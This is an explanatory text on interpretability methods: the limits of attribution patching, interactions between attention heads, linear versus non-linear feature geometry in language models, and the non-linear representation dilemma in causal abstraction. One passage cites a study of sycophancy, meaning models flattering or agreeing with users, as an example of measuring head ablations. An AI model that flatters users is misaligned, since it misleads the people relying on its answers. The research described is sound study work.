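The gradient ∇M gives the slope of the output at a, so the estimate is exact only if the output changes linearly. Suppose M = a², a = 1 and δ = 2. The slope is 2, so the estimate is 2 × 2 = 4, but the real change is 9 − 1 = 8. A second-order correction adds ½ δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. In this example H = 2, so the correction adds 4 and brings the estimate to 8.

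*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared the estimates with real patching. The table gives the average error on the five components with the largest effects, as a share of the range of true effects. The last column gives the error for a method that divides the patch into five steps and corrects each one.

| Model and task | Gradient only | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
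| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, indirect object | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

The gradient fails to predict a patch's effect when the output curves strongly along the direction of the patch. Most of this curvature comes from later parts of the network, and it had almost no correlation with the curvature of the patched neuron's own activation function. In Pythia, the patch was so large that a single correction overshot. For factual recall, where the researchers replaced a token with a random one, the error was still nearly half the range after five steps.

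Such errors can hide part of a circuit. One GPT-2 head that detects repeated names had the seventh-largest true effect on the indirect-object task, but it ranked 27th by gradient and 12th after the correction. A few components may account for most of the error. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), four accounted for 80% of it on GPT-2, which suggests combining gradients with a few real patches.

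Zhang and Wang's correction improves the estimate for each component, but adding the corrected estimates still treats interactions between components as zero. Including those interactions would require second derivatives for every pair of components, which would bring back the computation that attribution patching was meant to avoid.

### How large are interactions in practice?

Some interactions are large enough to reverse the ordering that a sum would predict. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, less than replacing the outputs of only the 26 heads in the indirect-object circuit. Wang and colleagues had found that replacing the outputs of the other 118 heads also lowers it somewhat, although they used average outputs as replacements. If the effects added up, replacing the outputs of every head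 should have lowered the logit difference more than replacing those of the circuit alone.

Heads that support repetition often overlap instead. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) removed five induction heads and the larger group around them, separately and together. In the four models where the five heads mattered on their own, the sum of the separate effects was well above the joint effect. This negative interaction could mean that the heads do the same work or that they depend on each other in sequence, and we can't tell which from the number alone.

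The result also depends on how researchers measure the output. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), which studies why models flatter or agree with users, measured the effects of removing heads by KL divergence. Removing the six most important heads together had 17% to 24% of the sum of their individual effects. With ten heads, the figure was 96% for one type of sycophancy and 127% to 148% for two others. But KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change in logits, so if two heads shift the logits equally and in the same direction, their joint KL divergence is about twice the sum of their individual divergences, even though the logit shifts add. A figure of 127% is therefore not clear evidence that the heads interact.

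Counting changed answers creates a similar problem. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) removed a group of 21 heads in the vision-language model Qwen-VL 7B and found that, for 85.5% of the answers that changed, no single head was enough to change the answer. In PaliGemma 3B the share was 35.3%. But individual heads did shift the margin between answers, so their effects on the margin could simply add up, with several heads needed to shift it far enough to change the answer.

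Other measurements are small or uncertain. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) removed attention heads and MLP neurons from medical language models. In one model, the joint effect was about 24% smaller than the sum. The interactions in the other models were much smaller, and the paper does not interpret them because nobody has replicated them. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) could measure an interaction on only three prompts, with values between 0.07 and 0.33, and calls the result suggestive at most.

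The best evidence for additivity comes from *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026), which studies how distracting words in the context change a model's answer. It divides the relevant heads into three groups and tests removing them in different combinations. Adding the groups' separate effects explained 57.2% of the variance in the results, and including every interaction between groups raised this only to 57.8%. This doesn't rule out strong interactions between heads within a group. In the invented example, treating A and B as one part gives a single effect of 2.0 with no interaction left to explain, but it no longer shows that either head can produce the effect alone.

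## Do language models store some features non-linearly?

Thresholds, products and softmax make a transformer's computation non-linear, but the activations between these steps can still represent each variable linearly. If they do, a researcher can swap a variable's value by swapping the activation's projection onto a linear subspace, and a non-linear change of coordinates would not improve the intervention.

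### One direction, several dimensions, or no subspace at all

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents in its activations. The simplest kind lies along one direction, and its strength is how far the activation extends in that direction. Other features occupy a plane or a larger linear subspace, so one number can't describe them, but a projection can still isolate them. A feature is non-linear in a stronger sense if no linear subspace isolates it from the other variables the network stores.

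Researchers often call features "non-linear" when they merely need several dimensions. An earlier title of *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) caused some of this confusion. Engels and colleagues now explain that their features are linear in that they lie in a low-dimensional subspace, and non-linear only in that this subspace has more than one dimension.

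A feature can trace a curve and still lie in a linear subspace. For example, the point (cos x, sin x) is a non-linear function of x, but the circle it traces lies in a plane, so a linear projection onto that plane isolates it.

### The weekday circle

Engels and colleagues searched for multi-dimensional features in the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders trained on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. To represent a circle with few active directions, an autoencoder tends to learn many similar directions that together cover the circle. The researchers therefore grouped similar directions and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. In both models, the days of the week lay in order around a circle in the activations rebuilt from one group, and the months did in those rebuilt from another.

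They also checked that these features could not be reduced to simpler ones. A feature counts as irreducible if no rotation and shift splits it into statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. They scored 1,000 groups from GPT-2 on approximate versions of these criteria, and the groups for days, months and years all ranked in the top 28.

Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0) and Wednesday at (−0.22, 0.97). An intervention that changes Monday to Wednesday has to copy both coordinates. Copying only the first gives (−0.22, 0), which is near the centre, in the direction halfway between Thursday and Friday. DAS can copy both by learning a two-dimensional subspace, so the circle doesn't require a non-linear method.

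The researchers tested the circles on prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 weekday problems and 125 of 144 month problems, and Llama 3 8B solved 29 and 143. At the token naming the day or month, they moved the activation to another point on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. It usually worked better than copying the five directions along which activations varied most. But copying those directions left the rest of the activation unchanged, so information about the original day or month may have remained there.

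GPT-2 has the same circles but solved only 8 weekday problems and 10 month problems, so a regular shape in a model's activations doesn't mean that the model can calculate with it.

### Does the model move around the circle?

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that when Llama-3.1-8B is asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 into February. Rotating six steps around a circle of months would give the same answer, but the model doesn't compute it that way.

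They used DAS to find where this happens. At the last token, they could swap the starting month with almost 100% accuracy just before the MLP in layer 18, but accuracy fell by about 80 percentage points just after it. That MLP therefore seems to combine the month with the number. A circle of answer months didn't appear at this token until layers 22 to 25. When the researchers copied the sum from "6+8=" into a month prompt, the model often answered "February". Across months, weekdays and hours, at least 40% of such transfers gave the predicted answer. Copying from month prompts into addition prompts never produced a month, and it produced the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high.

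This is compatible with the earlier interventions, because changing "Monday" to "Wednesday" at the input changes the answer whether the model then rotates a circle or converts the day into a number.

A second question is whether the points between two days mean anything. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moved Mistral's activation slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday, which suggests a continuous scale of time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found similar but small shifts in Llama-3.1-8B. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it by similar amounts.

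Gupta and colleagues then tested prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the weekday's activation halfway to the next or previous day changed the predicted hour by about a minute. Moving it equally far in a direction that separates early from late, outside the circle, changed the prediction by one to two hours. When they moved the activation steadily around the circle in layer 2, the model's output barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between, as one would expect if the model distinguishes seven states. The scores of the weekday words caused part of this pattern, but some of it remained after the researchers excluded those words.

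A smooth coordinate for position around the circle would therefore describe many states that Llama doesn't seem to use. There are only seven days to represent, so this may not hold for colours or other concepts that vary continuously.

### Numbers on a helix

Numbers have a more elaborate shape. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, modelled the activation for a number *a* as

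activation ≈ C · B(a)

B(a) = [ a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100 ]

C is a matrix fitted by linear regression. The first entry of B(a) grows steadily with *a*, and each remaining pair of entries traces a circle. On the circle with period 10, for example, 37 and 47 share a point because they have the same last digit. The line and the circles together form what the researchers call a generalised helix. The helix is a non-linear function of *a*, but it fits in a nine-dimensional linear subspace because B(a) has only nine entries.

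To test the formula, they ran GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, on a problem with the wrong number in it. They then replaced the activation at that number with the helix's prediction for the right one. The table shows how much this raised the score of the right answer in the best layer. For comparison, it also shows the results of replacing the whole activation and of using only its first nine principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most.

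| Problem | Whole activation | Nine principal components | Helix |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 |
| a mod 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 |

The helix does better than the principal components on three problems and worse on the other three. The helix is the function-plus-error rewrite with the error removed, so the shortfall shows that the formula leaves out something the model uses. The formula is not so flexible that it can fit any data, because a helix that the researchers fitted to the numbers in random order had no causal effect.

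Adding two numbers on a circle means adding their angles, and this requires multiplication:

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that the models they studied add in this way. If so, the models need a non-linear computation to combine two numbers that they store linearly.

### Counting characters along a curve

Claude 3.5 Haiku has to count characters to predict where lines end in text with a fixed line width. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) found that a linear probe could predict the number of characters since the last line break with an R² of 0.985. This might suggest that the model stores the count along a single direction.

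The researchers averaged the activations for each character count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages follow a twisting curve. Six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. The researchers then took a prompt whose last line had 42 characters and replaced its position in this six-dimensional subspace with the average for another count. As with the weekday circle, a linear swap was sufficient: it changed whether the model broke the line.

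The model uses extra dimensions partly because they make the points easier to tell apart. On a single line, 150 distinguishable points would need either very large activations or very small gaps. A curve that bends through several dimensions can keep the points apart without making the activations much larger.

The curve also makes it easier to compare the count with the line width. Suppose the count is at angle x on a circle of radius 1 and the line width is at angle y. Their dot product is cos(x − y), which is largest when the two are equal. If each were a single number, an attention head would multiply them, and the product would rise with either number, whether or not they matched. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that rotate one curve against the other, so that their scores peak when the count is slightly below the line width. Several heads with different offsets together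 give a precise estimate of the characters remaining.

Sparse features describe the same mechanism less compactly. Ten features each respond to a range of counts, and interpolating between them reproduces the curve well. The researchers say a dictionary imposes a "complexity tax" when it breaks one variable into many pieces. The geometric description avoids it, but they found the curve only because they knew which quantity to measure, and they say this approach takes a lot of researcher time.

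### Sequences stored by magnitude

The clearest example of a feature that no linear subspace isolates comes from gated recurrent units (GRUs) rather than transformers. GRUs read one token at a time and must carry the whole sequence in a single vector. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained GRUs to read up to nine random tokens and repeat them.

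The smallest GRUs gave every token a direction and every position a magnitude. A decimal number works in a similar way. The number 3.52 holds the digits 3, 5 and 2, but no multiplication by a constant isolates the 5. One has to identify the 3 and subtract it first. Changing the 5 to an 8, however, only takes adding 0.1 × (8 − 5). The researchers changed the token at position j by the same method:

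new state = old state + s_j × (vector for new token − vector for old token)

Here s_j is the scale for position j. They call this an onion representation because the network reads the largest layer first, removes it, and then reads the next.

They compared this intervention with two linear ones. One used DAS to look for a separate subspace for each token, and the other used it to look for a separate subspace for each pair of neighbouring tokens. The table shows how often the network produced exactly the intended sequence after each intervention.

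| Size of the state | Subspace per token | Subspace per pair | Onion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The first linear test was harder than the onion test because it replaced about half the tokens at once instead of one. But the test with pairs also replaced only one token, and it failed just as badly in the two smallest networks. Probes gave further evidence, since they could read the sequence from a 64-number state only by working through the tokens in order and removing each one, as the network does.

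Storing sequences this way is useful in small networks because it takes fewer directions. With 30 possible tokens, the onion representation needs 30 directions, whereas a separate direction for every token in every position would take nearly 300, which is a lot for 64 dimensions.

The bottom rows of the table show that the onion intervention also works in the largest networks, even though these have a separate linear subspace for each position. Csordás and colleagues suggest that it can imitate the way these networks store tokens closely enough to work. A successful non-linear intervention therefore doesn't show on its own that the storage is non-linear. The evidence for non-linear storage in the small networks also depends on the failure of the linear interventions there.

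It is unclear how much onion representations matter for transformers. They suit sequences that the network reads back in order, but they can't give direct access to an item in the middle. A transformer can also attend to earlier positions, so it needs less to pack a sequence into one vector. Csordás and colleagues believe that transformers could learn similar codes, but they didn't test this.

### The Othello board

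A linear search can also fail because the researcher is looking for the wrong variable. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) mentions a GPT model trained on games of Othello. Li and colleagues looked for whether each piece was black or white, and found a non-linear representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues later looked for whether each piece was "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move, and found that the representation was linear in those terms.

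Suppose the network stores m = 1 for "mine" and m = −1 for "yours", and separately stores t = 1 when black is about to move and t = −1 when white is. A piece is black if m and t are equal, so its colour is the product m · t:

| | Black to move (t = 1) | White to move (t = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Mine (m = 1) | Black | White |
| Yours (m = −1) | White | Black |

No straight line separates the two black cells from the two white ones, so a linear probe for colour fails even though both features are linear. A non-linear probe would succeed because it could compute the product of the features itself. Before concluding that a model stores a variable non-linearly, a researcher should therefore check whether the variable is a simple combination of others the model stores linearly.

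### Would interference ruin a non-linear code?

A theoretical argument also suggests that transformers should tend to store features linearly. The residual stream probably holds many more features than it has dimensions. This is possible because a high-dimensional space has room for a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions. But because these directions are not exactly perpendicular, each active feature slightly disturbs the reading of the others, so the code used to store them must tolerate small errors.

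A linear reading works well despite small amounts of interference. If interference adds 0.1 to a feature, the reading rises by 0.1 whether the feature's strength is 1 or 3. If the model reads the square instead, the same interference adds 0.21 at a strength of 1 and 0.61 at a strength of 3. Because the error depends on the feature's strength, it is harder for later layers to ignore or correct.

Onion codes are vulnerable to small disturbances. If three tokens have scales of 1, 0.1 and 0.01, a disturbance of 0.05 hardly affects the first but makes the second unreliable and the third unreadable. The GRUs may have avoided this problem because they had to store little besides the sequence, whereas a language model's residual stream carries many unrelated features.

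The argument is weaker against curves, and against non-linear readings in general. A threshold can remove interference, because a neuron that responds only to values above 0.2 is unaffected by a disturbance of 0.1 on an inactive feature. In Haiku, squeezing the counting curve into six dimensions makes the representations of some distant counts slightly similar. Gurnee and colleagues found that the softmax in attention suppresses these false matches. Bending the curve also keeps neighbouring counts further apart, so here curvature helps the model tolerate noise.

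Crowding can even favour non-linear codes. Csordás and colleagues point out that a large language model has to fit an enormous number of features into a relatively small residual stream, and this kind of pressure led the small GRUs to use magnitudes. Interference makes a transformer less likely to store many unrelated features in onion-like layers, but it doesn't rule out non-linear storage.

### How training produces linear directions

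Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, approach the question through training, and imagine a network that sees red and blue squares and circles. The average activation for each kind of object is the sum of a constant, a shape part, a colour part and an interaction part. The interaction part has one sign for red squares and blue circles and the opposite sign for red circles and blue squares.

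Let S be the shape part of a square and I the interaction part of a red square. Going from a circle to a square changes the activation by 2(S + I) if the object is red and by 2(S − I) if it is blue. Yang and colleagues measure how linear the shape feature is by the cosine similarity α between these two changes. With ν for the squared length of I divided by that of S, and with the two parts at right angles:

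α = (1 − ν) / (1 + ν)

If there is no interaction, α is 1 and shape has the same direction for both colours. They then derive the value that α reaches at the end of training:

final α = (1 − √(ν_input · ν_target)) / (1 + √(ν_input · ν_target))

ν_input and ν_target are the same ratio, measured in the network's inputs and in the outputs it has to learn. If both are 0.25, the final α is 0.75/1.25 = 0.6. If either is zero, it is 1. A network trained to name shape and colour separately should therefore learn perfectly linear features, because its targets contain no interaction.

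The exact result applies to a two-layer network with no non-linear function and assumes that the output layer is always optimal for the current hidden layer. Yang and colleagues extend the theory to deeper networks, where α is higher, and to very wide non-linear ones, where applying the non-linear function lowers α. They report evidence of this lowering in the language model Gemma 4 and the image model DINOv3. In another image network, α levelled off well below 1. The theory treats linearity as a matter of degree and doesn't predict that every concept in a trained model will have one fixed direction.

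An imperfect α affects interventions. A red square can be written as (1, 1, 1) for shape, colour and interaction, and a red circle as (−1, 1, −1). Changing only the shape coordinate of the red square gives (−1, 1, 1), which doesn't match any of the four objects. A non-linear map that recalculates the interaction from shape and colour would give the correct red circle. How much this error matters depends on how much the later layers use the interaction coordinate.

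### Are there examples in pretrained language models?

In 2025, Geiger and colleagues wrote that no causal variable was known to have a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. They knew of the onion codes and the Othello model, but neither involves a network pretrained on ordinary text. They also cited the weekday circles, which they described as multi-dimensional but linear. The counting curve in Haiku is linear in the same sense, because it lies in a linear subspace.

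Their statement is weaker evidence than it may seem. According to Csordás and colleagues, most causal methods intervene only on linear representations, and such methods can't find a variable that no subspace isolates. At best the search fails, which can happen for many reasons.

In 2026, Gupta and colleagues gave Llama prompts that varied in how certain they were about the day, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." As the two days became equally likely, the activation stayed in line with one of them instead of moving around the circle to the other. It moved towards the centre until its distance from the centre was 21% to 27% smaller than in prompts that were certain. The model seems to store the day in the angle and how certain the day is in the radius.

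If later layers use both the angle (the day) and the radius (the certainty), no linear subspace of this plane isolates the day. Suppose Monday is certain, at (1, 0), and Wednesday is uncertain, at 0.75 × (−0.22, 0.97) = (−0.17, 0.73). Copying both coordinates from the Wednesday run into the Monday run changes the day and the certainty together. Changing only the day means replacing the angle and keeping the radius, which gives (−0.22, 0.97). This requires a non-linear change of coordinates.

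So far, this pattern only describes where the activations lie. Engels and colleagues moved Mistral's activation to many different angles and radii, and their results suggest that the model uses the angle to determine the day. But they recorded only the model's top answer, so they couldn't tell whether the radius affects its certainty. One could also describe the pattern as seven directions, one per day, where the strength of the active direction represents certainty. This makes the activation a sum of fixed directions with non-linear coefficients, as in a sparse autoencoder.

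## Can an unrestricted non-linear map find any algorithm in any model?

A researcher would need a non-linear alignment map to test whether Llama uses the angle of its weekday circle separately from the radius. The definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible map. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with an unrestricted map, a network can pass the test for every algorithm that solves its task, so passing gives no information about how the network works.

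The resulting problem is called the non-linear representation dilemma. A researcher who allows only linear maps may miss variables that a network stores non-linearly, but one who allows every map will find whatever they look for. There is no accepted principle for setting a limit between these extremes.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem is about interchange interventions, in which every swapped-in value is one that the network produces on some input, possibly after earlier swaps. It holds under five assumptions:

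1. The inputs are countable, which means that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of text and of digital images.
2. No layer loses information, so two different inputs never produce the same activations. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights has this property with probability 1, ignoring rounding. An MLP can lack it, because ReLU erases the differences between negative numbers.
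3. Every output is reachable. For each possible output, every layer has some activation that makes the network produce it, although no real input needs to produce that activation. Some language models can't rank certain tokens first, but this seems to be rare.
4. The network has enough room for the algorithm's variables. It needs a neuron for each variable, in layers that follow the order of the algorithm's steps, and a spare neuron in every layer.
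5. The network already solves the task.

If all five conditions hold, then for any algorithm that solves the task, there is an invertible map at each layer such that the network and the algorithm agree after every swap, which makes IIA 100%.

### Why the proof works like a lookup table

The network in the earlier example adds three numbers and supposedly stores the sum of the first two. If it does, replacing the stored sum in the run on 1, 3, 5 with the one from the run on 4, 5, 6 should change the answer from 9 to 14.

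The proof labels each activation the network produces with a unique number and writes this label into every new coordinate. With two coordinates, the activation for 1, 3, 5 might become (0.31, 0.31) and the activation for 4, 5, 6 might become (0.72, 0.72). The first coordinate stands for the stored sum, and the second is spare. Because no information has been lost, each label identifies the whole input, so the first coordinate determines the sum of the first two numbers.

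Swapping the first coordinate gives (0.72, 0.31). No ordinary input has these coordinates, so the proof is free to choose which activation they translate back to. The two labels identify both inputs, which is enough to work out that the algorithm answers 14. The proof then picks an unused activation from which the rest of the network outputs 14:

| Run | New coordinates | Activation after translating back | Output |
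|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5 | (0.31, 0.31) | The original one | 9 |
| 4, 5, 6 | (0.72, 0.72) | The original one | 15 |
| 1, 3, 5 with the first coordinate from 4, 5, 6 | (0.72, 0.31) | An unused one that leads to 14 | 14 |

The proof does the same for every possible swap. There are always enough activations, because if one makes the network output 14, so do the uncountably many activations close enough to it. The map stays invertible because the proof never uses an activation twice. On a run without a swap, the map and its inverse cancel out and the network produces its ordinary output, which is why the network must already solve the task. If an algorithm has variables in several layers, the proof repeats this construction layer by layer and stores a record of the earlier swaps in the spare coordinates.

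None of this depends on how the network adds. A different algorithm might add the last two numbers first. It would store 5 + 6 = 11 on the second input, and copying this into the first run would give 1 + 11 = 12. The network can pass the test for this algorithm too if the map keeps the same labels and translates (0.72, 0.31) to an activation that leads to 12. The map stores the algorithm's answers, so the network only has to turn activations into outputs.

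Checking whether the patched activations look realistic would not necessarily expose this. The network outputs 14 on the ordinary input 4, 5, 5, so in the proof one could choose a patched activation arbitrarily close to the one for that input. An orthogonal matrix applies the same rotation to every activation, so it can't be used to choose the result of each swap separately.

### Reversible networks

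The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it by training. The map in the proof doesn't have to be continuous, so two nearly identical activations can have unrelated labels. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of different complexity and tested them on new examples.

Their simplest map is the identity, which leaves the activation as it is and swaps individual neurons. The next is an orthogonal matrix, as in DAS. The most complex is a reversible network, which splits the activation into two halves, u and v, and changes one half at a time:

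v′ = v + F(u)

u′ = u + G(v′)

F and G are small neural networks. Subtracting G(v′) from u′ recovers u, and then subtracting F(u) from v′ recovers v. This inversion works for any F and G, so the map can be strongly non-linear and still exactly invertible. The map from (u, v) to (u, v − u²) in the first section is half of such a step, with F(u) = −u². Researchers can make the map more complex by stacking more steps or enlarging F and G.

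### The equality task again

Sutter and colleagues repeated the original DAS experiment on a small network that decides whether two pairs of objects match. The score was again much lower in the third layer with orthogonal maps, but it was nearly perfect in every layer with a reversible network of ten steps.

The original experiment left open whether the trained network's third layer still keeps the two comparisons separate. A high score there is weak evidence that it does, because reversible networks also scored over 80%, where guessing would score about 50%, on the first layer of networks with random weights, which haven't learned to compare anything.

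The likely explanation is that the map itself does the comparison. The hidden layer of an untrained network still contains most of the information about its input. A reversible network can use this information to work out whether two objects are equal, and its inverse can then produce an activation that happens to trigger the required answer. This makes a powerful alignment map more misleading than a powerful probe, which only reads the activation and can't change it to control the output.

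Untrained networks can't do the task, so they don't satisfy the theorem's last assumption. They can still score well on IIA because it counts only runs with a swap, so wrong answers on ordinary inputs don't lower their score. A researcher could easily rule out these networks by first checking their accuracy on ordinary inputs.

### Two rival algorithms in one network

Another experiment by Sutter and colleagues can't be dismissed in this way, because its networks had learned the task. The task uses three comparisons, A, B and C, each true if two vectors are equal. The network has to compute "(A and B) or (B and C)", which is logically the same as "B and (A or C)". An algorithm can therefore start by computing "A and B" and "B and C", or by computing B and "A or C".

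The researchers trained one network to store the variables of the first formula in its second layer, and another to store those of the second. Both networks solved the task almost perfectly. For each one, the researchers then tested both algorithms in that layer:

| Variables the network learned to store | Algorithm tested | IIA, identity or orthogonal map | IIA, reversible network |
|---|---|---|---|
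| "A and B", "B and C" | (A and B) or (B and C) | About 100% | About 100% |
| "A and B", "B and C" | B and (A or C) | About 75% | Almost the same as for the other algorithm |
| B, "A or C" | B and (A or C) | About 100% | 100% |
| B, "A or C" | (A and B) or (B and C) | About 65% | 100% |

The simple maps correctly identified the algorithm each trained network had learned, while the reversible networks found both algorithms in each trained network. A network trained to store one set of variables could in principle also contain the other. Even then, we could not tell from the score which set the researchers had trained it to store.

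### Untrained language models

The same thing happened in language models. Sutter and colleagues used indirect-object prompts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". Their algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. Here the giver, Kristi, was named second, so the algorithm answers with the name that came first, "Juana". Swapping in the variable's value from a prompt where the giver was named first should change the answer to "Kristi".

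They tested four Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. They trained each map at the middle layer on a million swaps, each replacing half of the activation's new coordinates. Only the two largest models learned the task, yet reversible networks reached perfect or nearly perfect scores on untrained models of all four sizes. Scores were lower for the two smallest models after training, perhaps because their activations had come to point in similar directions, which makes information harder to extract.

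The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000. An eight-step reversible network scored almost perfectly at every stage of training, even before the model had learned anything. Networks of one or two steps reached a perfect score only later in training. Orthogonal maps came close to a perfect score only once the model was fully trained, and their scores rose roughly in line with its accuracy on the task.

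This pattern suggests that the linear score reflects something the model learns. Sutter and colleagues say it makes them lean towards the view that the model stores the variable linearly, but they can't justify the inference formally. Linear maps alone can't test that view, because using them already assumes it. The linear score was also sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, so some of the score may come from the linear map itself.

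### Where the maps failed

Reversible networks didn't always succeed. In the equality task, the researchers also tested an algorithm that stores a copy of the first object and computes the answer from it in a single step. IIA stayed near 50% for all three kinds of map.

The theorem suggests that a perfect map should exist here too, provided the network hasn't lost information. Sutter and colleagues ran 1.28 million inputs through the network and found no two with the same activation, so it seemed to have kept the information. They then trained a reversible network on only 1,000 examples, and it memorised them, scoring over 99% on those same examples. When they trained it on 1.28 million, it couldn't memorise them all and scored no more than 55% even on the examples it had trained on.

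The trained network had also made this table hard to build. The researchers compared pairs of inputs that give the same results for both comparisons with pairs that don't. Among the inputs themselves, the closest pairs with different results were about twice as far apart as the closest pairs with the same results, and in the third layer they were about 45 times as far apart. The network had pushed inputs with the same results together, so a map needs a lot of capacity to separate them again. This may also explain why the score for this algorithm rose somewhat in early training, especially in the third layer, and then fell.

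When a map has limited capacity, the model's own organisation affects which algorithms the map can find. But the result then depends on the size of the map, and a larger reversible network might find an algorithm that a smaller one missed.

Training the map can also fail for reasons unrelated to the model. On the untrained 31-million-parameter Pythia model, the map's loss stayed flat between steps 4,000 and 6,000 and then dropped suddenly. Anyone who stopped at step 5,000 would have concluded that there was no alignment. The researchers repeated the experiment on five versions of the 410-million-parameter model with different random starting weights. One version learned the task, but they couldn't find a good map for it, which they attribute mainly to poor training of the map.

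The most informative failure came when Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names for training and testing. In the main experiments, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. With separate names, even complex maps failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, reversible networks still scored perfectly and orthogonal maps scored reasonably well.

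The maps for the untrained model had apparently learned facts about particular names. The trained model seems to represent the sentence pattern independently of the names, so a map learned on one set of names also works on another. Testing on new names therefore distinguished a model that had learned the task from one that hadn't, whereas testing on new sentences did not.

### How far does generalisation solve the problem?

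Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that their proof amounts to a form of extreme overfitting. It constructs a map using perfect knowledge of the network and every input, and it doesn't imply that anyone could learn this map from limited data or that a learned map would work on new inputs. They conclude that generalisation should be crucial to this kind of analysis.

However, a map can generalise without revealing how the network works. In the equality task, every test input consisted of new random vectors, and reversible networks still scored over 80% on untrained networks. The rule "these two vectors are equal" may be simple enough for a map to learn from examples and apply to any vectors. The test with new names was more demanding, probably because no simple rule works for every name in the activations of an untrained language model.

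The test also covered only one algorithm, so it doesn't show whether a rival algorithm would pass on new names in the trained model. Researchers studying a real model usually need that comparison. Two rival algorithms can agree on every ordinary input, including new ones, and differ only in what they predict after a swap. A map that has learned to write in each algorithm's predicted answers could generalise to new names for both.

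They advise deciding case by case. Researchers who have reason to believe that a model stores the relevant features linearly may want to use linear maps. Others will have to examine how the score changes with the map's complexity. Researchers studying probes faced the same trade-off and developed several ways to measure it, such as control tasks and description length, but did not agree on a solution.

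### Replies from defenders of causal abstraction

The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised this problem in the 1980s and 1990s. They argued that if implementing a computation only requires some mapping between physical states and computational states, then almost anything implements almost any computation. David Chalmers replied that the mapping must also respect the causal relations between a system's parts. Geiger and colleagues, in their account of what it means to implement a computation, describe the new theorem as a stronger argument of this kind because it applies even when the mapping respects causal relations.

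They accept its conclusion for a minimal notion of implementation. If any map is allowed, every network that meets the assumptions implements every algorithm that solves its task. They don't find this absurd, because they start from the view that a good causal explanation of a system shows how to control it and what would happen if things were different. A perfect map does both, because it specifies exactly how to change one variable while leaving the others alone.

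But this control is of little use when the map works like the one in the proof. To build that map, one must already know the algorithm's answer to every swap and an activation that produces each answer, so using the map amounts to making the network give outputs one has already chosen.

An example from Geiger and colleagues shows how little it takes for a map to do this. A small circuit receives two shapes and two faces and has to decide whether both pairs have the same relation (same or different). It stores two bits, one for whether the shapes match and one for the final answer, and outputs the stored answer. It never stores whether the faces match.

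A simple invertible map can supply the missing variable, because the faces match exactly when the two stored bits are equal. In the new coordinates, the circuit appears to compare the shapes, compare the faces and then compare the two results. Suppose both pairs match, so the stored bits are 1 and 1. If a researcher changes "shapes match" to 0 and keeps "faces match" at 1, the algorithm's answer becomes 0. Translating back gives the stored bits 0 and 0, and the circuit outputs 0 as predicted, but it only reads out an answer that the map's inverse computed.

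Many people would say that this circuit doesn't really use the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues argue that this intuition is about whether the explanation is good, not whether the circuit implements the algorithm. They argue that a good explanation helps us predict what a system will do in situations we haven't observed. Researchers need such predictions because they see only a small sample of a model's behaviour, they often want to know how further training will change it, and most tasks have no exact boundary.

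Suppose a child can do the task with shapes and faces, and we think she compares each pair and then compares the results. If she can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we would expect her to do the task with shapes and arrows. If she fails, she was not using the algorithm in its general form. An explanation based on an arbitrary map doesn't let us predict this, because nothing determines how the map should treat arrows.

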